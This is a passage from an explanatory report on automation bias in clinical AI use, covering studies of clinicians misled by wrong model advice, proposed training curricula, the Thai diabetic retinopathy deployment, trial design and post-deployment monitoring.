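A practice session can also teach people to trust a model too much. This may have happened in the mammography experiment where wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked the 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a category that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's suggestion. The suggestion was right for all of the first ten mammograms, which served as a training set, and wrong for 12 of the next 40 (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023).

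| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were also swayed more when the suggested category was too high, with an average bias of 4.0 on the researchers' measure, compared with 1.2 for the very experienced radiologists.

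The radiologists had some reason to trust the system. A system that is right 70% of the time, as this one was on the last 40 mammograms, has only about a 3% chance of getting ten in a row right, while one that is right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance. The first ten cases were therefore good evidence that the system was reliable, but they were misleading because the researchers had picked them. Dratsch and colleagues had no group that saw errors during practice, so the experiment can't show how much the perfect start contributed. Wrong suggestions were also much more common than they would be in a working service.

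A practice session made up of randomly chosen cases can mislead in the same way. If a model is right 95% of the time, ten such cases will more often than not contain no error, and it takes 59 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Trainers therefore have to include errors deliberately. They should also tell trainees how common errors really are, or trainees who see wrong advice in half the practice cases will learn to ignore a good model.

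Some of those errors should be findings that the model fails to flag. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Clinicians who have practised only on false alarms may learn to question the model's marks but not to look for findings it has missed.

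### Courses about AI in general

A course on how AI works is easier to organise than lessons on one model, because it can serve a whole hospital. The most direct test of doctors with such training is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan by Qazi, Ali and colleagues. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

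Doctors who saw unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw suggestions with the errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three altered cases, they lowered the score on each of those cases by about 28 points.

So the course did not make doctors immune to wrong advice, but it may still have helped. The trial had no untrained group, and untrained doctors might have done worse. The comparison group received good suggestions, so part of the gap may come from the help the other group missed rather than from harm done by wrong advice. A companion trial with 60 doctors, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also recruited only trained doctors.

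General courses may also teach the wrong thing. Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about equally under both labels. If the difficulty lies in how doctors weigh any second opinion, teaching them facts about language models will be of limited help.

Shorter courses are easy to fit in but have even less evidence behind them. Stephenson, Daum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, ran a 30-minute workshop for residents at the Mayo Clinic. The residents put a fictional patient's problem to a chatbot of their choice, compared the answers in small groups, and then learned to check them by rephrasing the question, looking up the claims in a trusted source, and asking whether the advice suited the patient. In surveys, 60% felt confident about appraising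 AI output before the workshop and 80% did afterward. Stephenson and colleagues didn't test whether the residents had become better at it. If the residents hadn't improved, the extra confidence could do harm.

### Learning with the model's help

AI can also teach the clinical task itself. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 336 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital who had no experience reading scans. After a one-hour lecture on lung cancer, all the trainees watched a 25-minute workshop on ten real CT scans. For half of them, the workshop included a model's output for each scan, which outlined the suspicious spot and gave the probability of cancer and measurements such as the spot's size and density. The trainees then judged 30 new scans, 15 of which showed cancer, and half of each group had the model's help.

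Because the set was balanced, specificity follows from the published accuracy and sensitivity.

| Model's help | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 79% | 57% |
| In training only | 71.0% | 75% | 67% |
| In use only | 75.5% | 71% | 80% |
| In training and use | 81.3% | 83% | 79% |

Trainees who had seen the model's output during the workshop were 3.2 points more accurate when they later worked alone (interval 0.2 to 6.3), and 5.8 points more accurate when they worked with the model. The 2.6-point difference between these gains could be due to chance. Trainees who first saw the model's output when they began working with it were more accurate overall than those who never had it, but they missed more cancers (third row). Trainees who had also seen its output during the workshop did not miss more cancers.

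Training with the model helped because trainees agreed with it more often when it was right, not because they rejected more of its wrong advice. On the 25 of 30 scans where the model was right, trainees who used it without having trained with it disagreed with it 22.8% of the time, compared with 15.5% for those who had also trained with it. On the five scans where it was wrong, both groups disagreed about two-thirds of the time. Training therefore raised s_r, or gave the trainees a better first opinion, and left s_w unchanged.

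He and colleagues report that the trained group did reject more wrong advice in an analysis with a stricter cut-off, where the model's output counts as cancer only if the probability is at least 95%. By that standard the model was wrong on 13 scans, but at least eight of these showed cancers to which it had given a probability between 50% and 95%. A trainee who called one of those scans cancerous was scored as rejecting wrong advice while agreeing with the probability on the screen, so this analysis is weak evidence of better judgement.

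Even the best group was less accurate than the model, which was right on 83.3% of the scans, but a majority vote among three members of that group would have reached 88.8%. Voting helped less among trainees who had the model only in training. Their majority vote would have reached 73.3%, 6.4 points lower than if their errors had been independent. The shortfall was 5.1 points among trainees who never had the model and about 2 points among those who had it in use. A department that relies on double reading should therefore check whether its readers tend to make the same errors.

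In a second experiment with 240 other trainees, help from the model on earlier scans improved their unaided performance on later ones. Experienced doctors may respond differently. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 endoscopists whose adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their centres began to use detection software routinely. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so differences in patients or season may explain the fall. Until there is better evidence, it is sensible for training to include some cases without the model.

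### Teaching people to allow for their own fatigue

None of these studies taught users to adjust their reliance on AI to their own fatigue or workload. The registration of Qazi's trial, copied in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists fatigue during long shifts as one of the factors behind uncritical acceptance of AI advice. However, the trial randomised doctors only by the quality of the advice.

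Such a lesson could teach clinicians to change their default with their workload when they disagree with the model. For example, a clinician who is right on 92% of cases when fresh and 80% when overloaded might use a model that is right on 86% and makes independent errors. When the two disagree, the clinician is right 65% of the time if fresh, but the model is right 61% of the time if the clinician is overloaded. In a quiet department, the clinician should therefore keep their first answer unless something about the case favours the model. In a busy one, they should take the model's answer unless there is a specific reason against it, such as an examination finding that the model never received.

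A default like this takes no time, which matters because pressure can make people either accept advice without checking it or ignore it. But people can't be relied on to notice when they should switch. In the logic-puzzle experiments, the volunteers who over-relied most reported feeling less pressure. It would be safer to use an outside signal, such as the number of patients waiting per doctor or the hours since the shift began.

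Teaching clinicians to defer to the model when tired could also do harm. A doctor who learns this may start to defer on every afternoon case. English breast-screening readers showed no significant fall in cancer detection across 200 cases, so there would be no basis for telling them to trust a model more towards the end of a session. A hospital should teach this default only where its own measurements show that its clinicians become less accurate than the model under heavy workload.

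### A proposed curriculum

The following curriculum is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It assumes a hospital that has measured its clinicians' accuracy in quiet and busy periods and knows how the model performs on its own patients. The first session takes about 80 minutes.

1. *What the model is not given (10 minutes).* A one-page card lists the model's inputs and what a doctor would normally consider that is missing from them. It also states that the model's score already reflects what is visible on the image, because people who know which inputs are missing may still count the same shadow twice.
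2. *Where the model fails and where clinicians fail (20 minutes).* Trainees learn three to five rules drawn from the hospital's own cases. Each starts from the clinician's first impression, like the instruction for prostate grades, and comes with several examples.
3. *How accuracy changes over a shift (10 minutes).* Trainees see the department's figures for quiet and busy periods, with their uncertainty and without names, and learn which default applies in each. If the figures show no change, the lesson says so.
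4. *Practice (40 minutes).* Trainees judge archived cases, half of them without a time limit and half at the pace of a busy hour, with interruptions. A few cases come without the model.
5. *Refresher (15 minutes, after each model update).* Trainees learn which rules have changed and practise on cases where the old and new versions differ.

The mixture of reading and practice is based on a study from outside medicine. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, had 60 people play a simulated surveillance game with an AI-controlled aircraft. Those who had read a six-page description of the AI adopted good strategies soonest, but their excessive caution limited their scores. Those who had instead practised with the AI experimented more but understood less about how it worked. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured training and free exploration.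 Most participants found the AI's formulas too complex to use during play, which is another reason to teach a few rules and leave out the technical detail.

Refreshers matter because an update to the model can turn a good rule into a bad one. Suppose a new version is right on 95% of wrists in plaster, up from 60%. Doctors who still ignore it on those wrists will get 48 of 60 right, while the model would get 57. Between updates, one or two rules could appear beside the model's result in the image viewer, since half of the pathologists in Cai and colleagues' test didn't mention the main instruction even with a weekly summary. If there were too many of these notes, doctors would dismiss them as they do other alerts.

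### A sample exercise

This exercise is for emergency doctors who use a model that scores chest X-rays for pneumothorax. A score above 50 counts as positive. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a similar format for medical students, who heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do and then worked in a web application with a built-in chatbot.

The doctor sees the film and a few lines about the patient, records an answer, sees the model's score and gives a final answer. The CT result and the point of the case follow at once. There are 24 cases, 12 without a time limit and 12 with 20 seconds each for the film. The model is wrong in eight of them, four times with a false alarm and four times with a miss, and the instructor says at the start how much rarer errors are in routine use. Four invented cases show the range:

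| What the doctor learns about the patient | Pace | Score | CT result | Point of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25, sudden chest pain, less air moving on the left | Untimed | 91 | Pneumothorax | The examination and the model agree, so there is no reason to delay |
| Aged 82, loose skin, X-ray taken lying down, equal breath sounds | Untimed | 78 | Clear | A skin fold can imitate the edge of a collapsed lung, and the model never received the breath sounds |
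| Car crash, X-ray taken lying down, falling oxygen level | Timed | 12 | Pneumothorax | A low score is not a reason to ignore a patient who is getting worse |
| Aged 40, short of breath, nobody has listened to the chest yet | Timed | 85 | Pneumothorax | A hurried glance that finds nothing is a weak reason to overrule the model |

In the fourth case, the doctor is tempted to reject the model's score after a quick look at the film. The right response is to accept the score for the moment and listen to the chest, which takes less than a minute and provides the information the model lacks.

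At the end, the software counts how often the doctor adopted right advice after a wrong first answer, and wrong advice after a right first answer, separately for timed and untimed cases. Each doctor sees at most four cases of each kind of model error at each pace, so these counts are too small to grade individual doctors. Pooled over 20 doctors, they would show roughly whether time pressure raises or lowers s_r or s_w in that department.

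To find out whether the curriculum works, hospitals could randomise doctors to take it now or some months later, and test both groups on new cases before the second group starts. People's accuracy in the road-image experiment had a standard deviation of about 10 points. If doctors vary as much, hospitals would need about 60 doctors in each group to detect a gain of 5 points, so several hospitals would have to take part.

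## Testing the pair under working conditions and monitoring it in use

Trained clinicians and an accurate model can still do badly together if the clinic is busier or darker than the place where the developers tested the model, or has a worse internet connection. Google Health had all three problems when it introduced a model for diabetic eye disease in Thailand.

### Diabetic eye screening in Thai clinics

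Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand has about 4.5 million patients to screen but only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the images to a specialist, who can take ten weeks to reply. Google's model for reading these images was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle answer within ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the model.

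The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones to protect its accuracy. Even if it was right on 90% of the images it accepted, it gave an immediate correct answer for no more than about 72% of all images. The share of patients affected may have been larger than the share of images rejected. If one in five images is rejected and a rejected image of either eye leads to a referral, 20% of patients are referred for this reason when both of a patient's images are always rejected together, and 36% when rejections occur independently.

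Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, which the nurses often thought unnecessary. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. With one photograph per eye, uploads alone would limit a clinic to 20 to 30 patients an hour. One nurse said that patients had waited since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in two hours. Testing the system on good photographs, with no patients waiting, could not have revealed these problems.

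The researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patients' medical records and referred only patients who needed it (Beede, 2020, in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The tool also let nurses identify a positive result on the spot and refer the patient sooner.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) later evaluated the system at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The system's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for specialists, but problems with internet connections, camera operators and cameras remained, according to the commentary *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*. A model can therefore stay accurate in a clinic that still struggles to use it. An evaluation should count rejected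 images, delays and unnecessary referrals as well as right and wrong answers.

### What reliance experiments leave out

In the usual experiment on reliance, a clinician reviews a case, sees the model's output and decides, and the researchers count how often the decision matches the output. Sivaraman and colleagues object that this gives the model a role it may not have at work. On a ward, an alert may appear too late to be useful, after the doctor has entered the order. Clinicians may also use a model in ways the experiment doesn't count, such as showing its explanation to a colleague to justify a decision. Results for a model that gives second opinions may not apply to one that sends alerts.

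Sivaraman and colleagues recommend choosing the behaviour to measure and then making the test as realistic as possible. For example, radiologists could write a free-text diagnosis, as they would for a patient, instead of accepting or rejecting a label. The researchers would still measure reliance where that suits the task. A hospital still needs the two switching rates, s_r and s_w, but it should measure them while clinicians face interruptions and a queue, and record how long each decision takes.

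### Joint Activity Testing

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University developed Joint Activity Testing to find out how people perform when their model performs badly. The method gives people and the model increasingly challenging cases, including some where the model does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it fails. They report the results for each of these groups separately because an average can hide rare but severe failures.

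In the three researchers' largest test, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Everyone saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, they also saw the model's predicted risk of an emergency, its annotations of the relevant data, both or neither. The researchers' article, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

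The percentages describe changes in how well the ratings separated emergencies from other patients. Suppose that, without AI, participants give emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients an average of 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline closes it, so the ratings no longer help to identify emergencies. A 120% decline reverses it, so participants are more worried about the other patients than about the emergencies.

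The model and the participants had complementary strengths, as the model struggled with some cases that participants handled easily on their own. Participants lost this advantage when the model's predictions were misleading, even though the evidence against those predictions was on the same screen. Adding annotations made no significant difference. Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the annotations.

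Most participants were students, and ten selected cases can't show how often a model misleads nurses in practice. If every prediction were either very good or very bad, with effects of +60% and −108% respectively, the model would do harm on average only if more than 36% of its predictions were very bad. Many models would stay below that rate and still leave nurses unable to recognise the occasional emergency that the model misses.

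The four conditions did not vary workload, but a hospital could add workload to the test. In a small version, 12 clinicians would each judge 36 archived cases, split equally among good, mediocre and poor model output. They would do half the cases at a quiet pace and half at a busy one, with the two halves reversed for six of the clinicians. This would give 72 answers for each combination of model performance and pace, with a margin of error of at least ten percentage points. The test could detect a collapse like the one among the nurses, but not a small change.

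### A trial in the working department

A test on archived cases can include deliberately wrong advice, which would be unethical with real patients. The hospital can then run a trial in the department, randomised by case or by shift, to find out whether the tool helps under real conditions.

If a trial randomises by case, the software shows or withholds the model's result for each new patient. The same clinicians work with and without advice in the same hour, so differences between staff and shifts largely cancel out. But advice on one patient can affect the next. In the Thai clinics, slow uploads held up the whole queue. They would have delayed both groups in a trial randomised by case, so comparing the groups would not have revealed the problem. Clinicians who see advice on only some cases may also use it differently from those who see it on all of them.

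If shifts are randomised to have the tool on or off for everyone, the comparison includes these effects on the queue and on habits. Each clinician should work both kinds of shift. Where a department can't keep switching the tool on and off, several sites can start using it one after another in random order (a stepped-wedge design). Sánchez mentions a trial of this kind in acute stroke care. The analysis of a stepped-wedge trial has to separate the tool's effect from other changes over time.

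The trial should record load at every decision, but AI can change the load. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading cut the screen-reading workload by 44%. If a tool shortens the queue in an emergency department, only exceptionally bad days will still count as busy when the tool is on, so comparing busy periods with and without it would be biased against the tool. A trial that randomises by shift should therefore define busy periods by new arrivals per clinician on duty, which the tool is unlikely to change. A trial that randomises by case can use the number of patients waiting just before the software assigns the case.

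The hospital should fix these definitions before the trial starts. In the Wuhan colonoscopy data, the extra benefit late in the session depended on the choice of cut-off time. Even with fixed definitions, a larger benefit during busy periods doesn't prove that the clinicians' tiredness caused it, because the patients may also be different.

Specialists who don't know whether the clinician had advice should decide which answers were right. The trial should report separately on cases where the model was wrong. Estimating s_w to within ten percentage points takes about 100 cases where the clinician's first answer was right and the model was wrong. If the model is right 86% of the time, as in the earlier examples, and its errors are independent of the clinician's, this means collecting first answers on about 750 cases in quiet periods and 860 in busy ones.

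### How many cases the trial needs

Suppose clinicians without AI are right on 88% of cases in quiet periods and 80% in busy ones, and AI raises these figures to 91% and 86%. The gain averages 4.5 points and is 3 points larger in busy periods. If a test has equal numbers of quiet and busy cases, with AI used in half of each, the usual sample-size formula gives about 1,800 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the average gain. Detecting the 3-point difference between the two gains takes about 16,300 cases, or nine times as many.

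There are two reasons for this. First, all the cases contribute to the estimate of the average gain, while the difference subtracts one uncertain gain from another. This doubles the standard error, and bringing it back down takes four times as many cases. Second, the difference is smaller than the average gain by a factor of 1.5, which multiplies the number of cases by a further 1.5², or 2.25.

| Accuracy without AI, quiet and busy | Gain, quiet and busy | Cases to detect the average gain | Cases to detect the difference in gain |
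|---|---|---|---|
| 92% and 80% | 0.9 and 6.4 points | 2,500 | 4,300 |
| 88% and 80% | 3 and 6 points | 1,800 | 16,300 |
| 88% and 80% | 4 and 5 points | 1,800 | 147,000 |

The first row uses the clinicians from the earlier examples, who benefit little from advice unless they are overloaded. A single hospital might detect a difference that large. It could not detect the 1-point difference in the last row, but a difference that small would rarely affect how the hospital uses the tool.

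If the trial measures sensitivity instead of accuracy, only patients with the disease count toward the sample size. With the percentages in the second row and the Mardin rate of pneumothorax, the trial would need about 231,000 X-rays to include 16,300 such patients.

Randomising by shift takes more cases again because cases from the same shift resemble each other. They share staff, patients from the same day and perhaps a broken scanner, so 40 cases from one shift tell the hospital less than 40 cases from 40 shifts. The usual correction multiplies the number of cases by:

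1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of cases per shift, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in accuracy that comes from differences between shifts. With 40 cases a shift and an ICC of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.78. To measure the average gain, the trial would need about 3,200 cases, or 81 shifts, which takes six weeks at two shifts a day. To measure the difference in gain between quiet and busy shifts, with each whole shift counted as one or the other, it would need about 29,000 cases, or 726 shifts, which takes a year. If workload varies within each shift, measuring the difference may take fewer cases, because factors that affect the whole shift partly cancel out when its quiet and busy periods are compared.

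Most hospitals would have to pool their data with others to measure how the gain from AI differs between busy and quiet periods. A single hospital can run the smaller trial and report the gain at each level of load with its margin of error. With 1,800 cases randomised individually, the margin of error for the difference in gain is about 6 points either way. A result of "3 points larger, give or take 6" doesn't establish that AI helps more in busy periods or that its benefit is the same all day.

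### Patients whose outcome nobody knows

Hospitals often learn the true diagnosis only for patients who had further tests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with a chest X-ray go on to have a CT scan, which shows a pneumothorax in 60. Doctors working with the model had called 57 of those 60 X-rays positive, an apparent sensitivity of 95%. Specialists then review a random 90 of the 900 patients who had no scan and find one missed pneumothorax. This suggests about ten misses among the 900, which would make the true sensitivity 57 out of 70, or 81%.

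One miss in 90 gives a very uncertain estimate. The true number of misses among the 900 could be anywhere from almost none to about 54, so the sensitivity could be as low as 50%. Reviewing every case in which the doctor rejected the model's positive result, plus a random sample of the cases both called clear, would find more misses for the same effort. In an English evaluation of automated eye screening, people similarly assessed every positive case and a random 10% of the negative ones, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

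A heavy workload makes this problem worse. If busy doctors order fewer CT scans, the hospital discovers fewer of their misses, and their sensitivity may appear to rise when it has actually fallen. AI adds a similar distortion when a positive score prompts a scan the patient would not otherwise have had. The random review should therefore cover the same share of untested patients in quiet and busy periods, with and without the tool.

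Sánchez reports that in MASAI, 1.55 cancers per thousand women appeared between screening rounds with AI-supported reading, compared with 1.76 with standard reading. Even with 105,934 women, the confidence interval for the ratio of these rates was wide enough to include no difference (0.65 to 1.18), so one hospital would have too few such cancers to use them as an early warning.

### What to log

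After the trial, the hospital needs a smaller routine record of the same things.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Load | Patients waiting and new arrivals per clinician on duty, hours since the shift began, cases since the last break |
| Clinician's first view | An answer before the model's result appears, on a random one in 20 cases |
| Advice | The model's score and version, when the result appeared, whether the clinician opened it, and any rejected images |
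| Final decision | The decision, the time it took and the reason for overruling the model |
| Outcome | The later diagnosis or blind review, and why the patient had further tests |

Answering first added 14 seconds in the timed puzzle experiment. If clinicians answer first in one case in 20, that averages less than a second per case. The log contains individual clinicians' mistakes, so the hospital should report group figures and delete the names, for the same reasons as with deferral systems.

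### Signs of over-reliance and of ignored advice

The log can reveal a change in reliance before any outcomes arrive. Suppose clinicians' first views match the model on 80% of the sampled cases, while their final decisions match it on 98% of the other cases. The advice has then settled about 18 of every 20 disagreements in the model's favour, a switching rate of 90%. If final decisions match on only 81%, the rate is 5%, and the clinicians are mostly ignoring the advice. In general:

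switching rate = (final agreement − first agreement) / (1 − first agreement)

The hospital should calculate this rate separately for quiet and busy periods, since the mix of cases may differ. A rise from 40% to 90% when the department fills up suggests that clinicians have stopped checking the model. Deferring to it may still be the best policy if the model is far more accurate than they are, so the hospital has to compare s_r and s_w once it knows the outcomes. Both rates come from cases where clinicians gave a first view. People who answer first tend to rely less on advice, so the rates may understate over-reliance in the other cases.

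Other signs of over-reliance are shorter reading times after a positive or negative result appears, more missed disease among cases the model called clear, and a doctor's acceptance of wrong advice in an archived test. Unopened results and a low s_r suggest that clinicians are ignoring useful advice. Quick dismissals and overrides for lack of capacity are weaker evidence of this.

### How often to check unassisted performance

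The sampled first views also show whether clinicians are losing skill. Sánchez concludes from the wider evidence that both assisted and unassisted performance need to be measured directly. In a department that reads 100 limb X-rays a day, sampling one in 20 gives about 450 first views a quarter. If specialists check them all, comparing two quarters would reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 86% to 79%, but not a much smaller one. Monthly checks would mostly produce noise, so reporting quarterly and comparing yearly makes more sense.

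Colonoscopy units can't record what a doctor would find alone while the detection tool is drawing boxes, so they need some procedures without it. To detect a 6-point fall in adenoma detection rate (ADR), like the one among Polish endoscopists after their centres adopted AI, a unit needs about 820 unassisted colonoscopies in each period. A unit that performs 8,000 a year could switch the tool off for a random tenth of them and compare one year with the next. Those patients would lose whatever benefit the tool brings, so a unit that finds a large benefit may prefer to test its doctors on recorded videos.

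### What should trigger a change

No single threshold for intervening suits every hospital. *From model failure to system harm* argues that acceptable rates of errors and alerts depend on staffing, the patients' underlying risk and the capacity for follow-up, so each hospital has to set its own limits in advance and test them. The following triggers are a starting point.

| What the hospital finds | First response |
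|---|---|
| Advice lowers accuracy at one level of load | At that level, show the result only after the clinician's first answer, or hide it |
| The model is less accurate than the figure that justified its coverage | Return its cases to clinicians until somebody finds the cause |
| Unassisted accuracy falls below the agreed limit | Schedule more work without the tool and repeat the training |
| Rejected images or delays exceed the agreed limit | Let staff proceed without the result, with specialist review of rejected images |
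| The hospital installs a new model version or scanner, or changes its staffing | Repeat the archived test and update the expected figures |

A hospital that checks too many figures will react to chance variation. Five measures at two levels of load, checked monthly, make 120 checks a year. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital will get about six a year when nothing has changed. It can avoid most unnecessary changes by reviewing more cases after the first alarm and acting only if the new cases confirm it. A serious injury needs an immediate investigation whatever the averages show.

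The response to a failure should address clinicians as well as the software. Morey and colleagues warn that a patch can remove one fault and introduce another, and that no test finds every fault. They recommend working on clinicians' ability to recognise the model's failures and recover from them. After a serious failure, the hospital could add a similar case to its archived test and check whether clinicians now catch the failure at both a quiet and a busy pace.

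### What regulators say about user performance

The US regulator has begun to ask how clinicians use AI devices, but much of its work on monitoring is unfinished. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) says that user behaviour and the way a device fits into the workflow may affect its performance. It asks how clinicians' patterns of use influence performance over time, what should trigger closer evaluation, and which kinds of training keep use safe. It notes that developers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict the devices' behaviour in changing conditions. The document sets no requirements and says it is neither draft nor final guidance.

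The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime also covers monitoring after deployment. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the agency planned to issue a final version. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI guidance among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a separate discussion paper on devices based on generative AI, asking for views on monitoring, among other topics.

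Morey and colleagues argue that Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST call for people to oversee AI without examining how the AI changes those people's decisions. A hospital that wants to know how its clinicians perform with a model when the department is full should have a contract that requires the manufacturer to supply the necessary data, including the model's scores, version numbers and display times. The manufacturer is unlikely to know how many patients were waiting, so the hospital has to add that itself.
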